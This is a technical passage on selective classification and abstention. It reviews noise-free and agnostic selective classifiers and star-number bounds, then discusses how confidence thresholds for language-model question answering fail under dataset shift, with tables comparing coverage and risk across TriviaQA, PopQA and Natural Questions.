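El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, studied how a system can avoid errors altogether without a confidence threshold. The system keeps every classifier in a given class that makes no mistakes on the labelled examples, and answers a new question only if all of these classifiers agree. If the labels are correct and the class includes the true rule, that rule is among the classifiers kept, so any unanimous answer is right.

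The whole price is in coverage. As *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) states the result, coverage on the next question is

1 − P(the remaining classifiers disagree),

and no other rule that never errs can do better.

Suppose a number between 0 and 1 counts as "high" if it lies above some unknown cut-off. After 99 random examples, the gap between the highest "low" number and the lowest "high" one covers about 2% of the range on average. Every cut-off inside the gap fits the examples, so the system abstains there and answers the other 98%, always correctly. *The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient* (2017) describes several settings where coverage grows similarly with the number of examples.

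In other settings, coverage doesn't grow with more examples. Suppose all the examples lie on a circle and the classifiers are straight lines that put one label on each side. A line can always separate a single point from the rest, so however many points with the same label the training data contains, some line fits them all and gives the next point the other label. The system therefore abstains. *Learning to Abstain From Uninformative Data* (2023) cites a theorem from El-Yaniv and Wiener's paper on this kind of failure, in which the rule answers no questions.

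The two cases differ in their star number. This is the size of the largest set of examples on which, starting from some classifier in the class, one can change the label of any single example and no others in the set by switching to another classifier in the class. It is 2 for cut-offs on a line and infinite for straight lines in a plane. According to *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023), a rule that never errs can guarantee a shrinking share of abstentions for every distribution of questions only if the star number is finite. In that case, it can keep the number of abstentions in T questions to at most about the star number times log T.

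None of this fits language models well. You can learn almost nothing about one person's birthday from another's, so networks that match every labelled birthday can still disagree on almost any new one. Requiring them all to agree would leave almost no questions to answer. Nobody can list these networks, and nobody knows whether any setting of a model's weights answers every question correctly. The labels also contain mistakes, as the human review of Terven and colleagues' grading showed, and a single wrong label can remove the true rule from the set.

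*Agnostic Selective Classification* (Wiener and El-Yaniv, 2011) drops the assumption of a perfect classifier. Its system aims to match the best classifier in the class on every question it answers, so it can still make that classifier's errors. Under a condition on how errors are distributed, the share of abstentions shrinks with more training examples. The method has to find the classifier with the fewest training errors, which is computationally hard, so Wiener and El-Yaniv approximate it in practice.

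### Thresholds applied to a different dataset

All the bounds so far assume that the new questions come from the same source as the labelled ones. Moon tested what happens when they don't by fitting the recalibration curve for 12 small checkpoints on TriviaQA and applying it to PopQA, then doing the reverse. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer earned 0, and an abstention earned points equal to the threshold.

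| Labels from | Tested on | Coverage at 0.75 | Score compared with never answering | Implied accuracy of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | PopQA | 29% | −0.066 | about 52% |
| PopQA | TriviaQA | 11% | +0.015 | about 89% |

The last column is the score relative to never answering, which equals coverage × (accuracy − 0.75). It is approximate because the other figures are averages over the checkpoints. With labels from TriviaQA, the system released answers to PopQA questions as if at least three-quarters of them would be right, but nearly half were wrong. With labels from PopQA, it answered few TriviaQA questions and got far more of them right than the threshold required. This error was safe but reduced coverage, since a more lenient threshold would probably have released many more acceptable answers.

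The transfer changed how many answers the system released but not their ranking, because recalibration doesn't reorder them. Labels from PopQA could have corrected the cut-off. Moon notes that the two datasets differ in topic, difficulty and popularity, so the test can't show which difference caused the problem.

A policy chosen on one dataset without using P(True) can fail on another in the same way as a threshold. Moon used the TriviaQA labels to choose between three policies for PopQA: the stated rule alone, the rule with the line offering "I abstain", and never answering. At 0.75, Moon chose the "I abstain" prompt for 11 of the 12 checkpoints, and the chosen policies scored 0.071 more than the transferred threshold. At 0.5, Moon chose the stated rule alone for 10 of the 12, and the chosen policies scored 0.062 less than never answering and also less than the transferred threshold.

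### Likelihood-ratio selection

If the questions change, a better score may keep its ranking even when the threshold moves. Heng and Soh (2026), in *Know When to Abstain*, looked for such a score in classical statistics. They treat "the answer is right" and "the answer is wrong" as competing hypotheses and score each input x by the likelihood ratio

p_c(x) / p_w(x),

where p_c describes the inputs that the classifier gets right and p_w those it gets wrong. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from 1933, implies that this score is the best possible: among all rules that withhold the same share of right answers, a cut-off on the ratio releases the fewest wrong ones.

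By Bayes' rule, the ratio is closely related to η, the chance that the answer is right. If a is the classifier's overall accuracy,

p_c(x) / p_w(x) = [η / (1 − η)] × [(1 − a) / a].

The ratio rises with η, so ranking by either gives the same order. The lemma therefore suggests other ways to estimate the same ideal.

One estimate compares how close an input's internal features are to those of labelled examples the classifier got right and to those of examples it got wrong. An input that is mostly near examples the classifier got wrong gets a low score, even if the classifier is confident. The estimate then adds a multiple of an ordinary confidence score, such as the gap between the two highest logits.

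The tests used covariate shift, where the inputs differ from the training data but the possible labels stay the same, as when a classifier trained on photographs of cats has to recognise paintings of them. With CLIP, a model that matches images to text, the average AURC over ImageNet and six altered versions was 0.084 for the highest class probability, 0.057 for the logit gap and 0.050 for the best combination. On Amazon reviews from outside the training population, the best combination lowered AURC only from 0.139 to 0.136. Heng and Soh leave generative language models to future work.

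The AURC measures ranking over all thresholds, so these results don't show how to set one. The formula above shows why a fixed cut-off can fail. Suppose the classifier is right on 60% of the old questions and the developer wants η ≥ 0.75. Odds of 3 to 1, multiplied by 0.4/0.6, give a cut-off of 2 on the ratio. If accuracy drops to 40% on new questions while p_c and p_w stay the same, answers at that cut-off have odds of 2 × 0.4/0.6, or 4 to 3. They are right only 57% of the time, although the ranking is unchanged. Estimating the new accuracy on some labelled questions would correct the cut-off in this example, but may not be enough in a real shift, where p_c and p_w may change too.

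### Margins and errors of unknown size

Raising the threshold from τ to τ + ε keeps η above τ if the score never exceeds η by more than ε. It also keeps average accuracy above τ if, at each score above τ + ε, the share of right answers is at most ε below the score. The binomial calculation gives a defensible margin for sampling error, because the size of that error depends on the number of labels. It can't give a margin for a change in the questions, because the old labels contain no information about how large the change will be.

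The table shows what can happen when a developer adds a generous margin of 0.25 to a threshold of 0.65 for the selector of Terven and colleagues. Both settings use the panels of 200 questions and the TriviaQA calibration.

| Test set | Coverage at 0.65 | Coverage at 0.90 | Risk at 0.65 | Risk at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 42.3% | 10.3% | 14.2% | 1.6% |
| Natural Questions | 15.3% | 2.2% | 41.3% | 38.5% |

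On TriviaQA, the margin removes most of the errors, though the error rate was already well below the 35% that a threshold of 0.65 permits. On Natural Questions, it removes about six-sevenths of the answers, and the error rate stays above 35%. That rate comes from only 13 released answers, so the true rate could be much lower, but the margin clearly didn't produce the improvement it did on TriviaQA.

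Moon's transferred threshold would have needed an even larger margin. The answers released on PopQA all scored above 0.75, but only about 52% were right, so the scores overstated accuracy by at least 23 points on average. Raising the threshold by that much, to 0.98, would leave almost no answers.

A few labels from the new source are more useful than a wide margin chosen without any. At 29% coverage, about 70 labelled PopQA questions would yield 20 released answers. If the true error rate were 25%, the chance of ten or more errors among those 20 would be only about 1%, so ten errors would be strong evidence against the threshold. Certifying a selective risk of 5% at the same coverage would take at least 200 labelled questions, even if every released answer were right.
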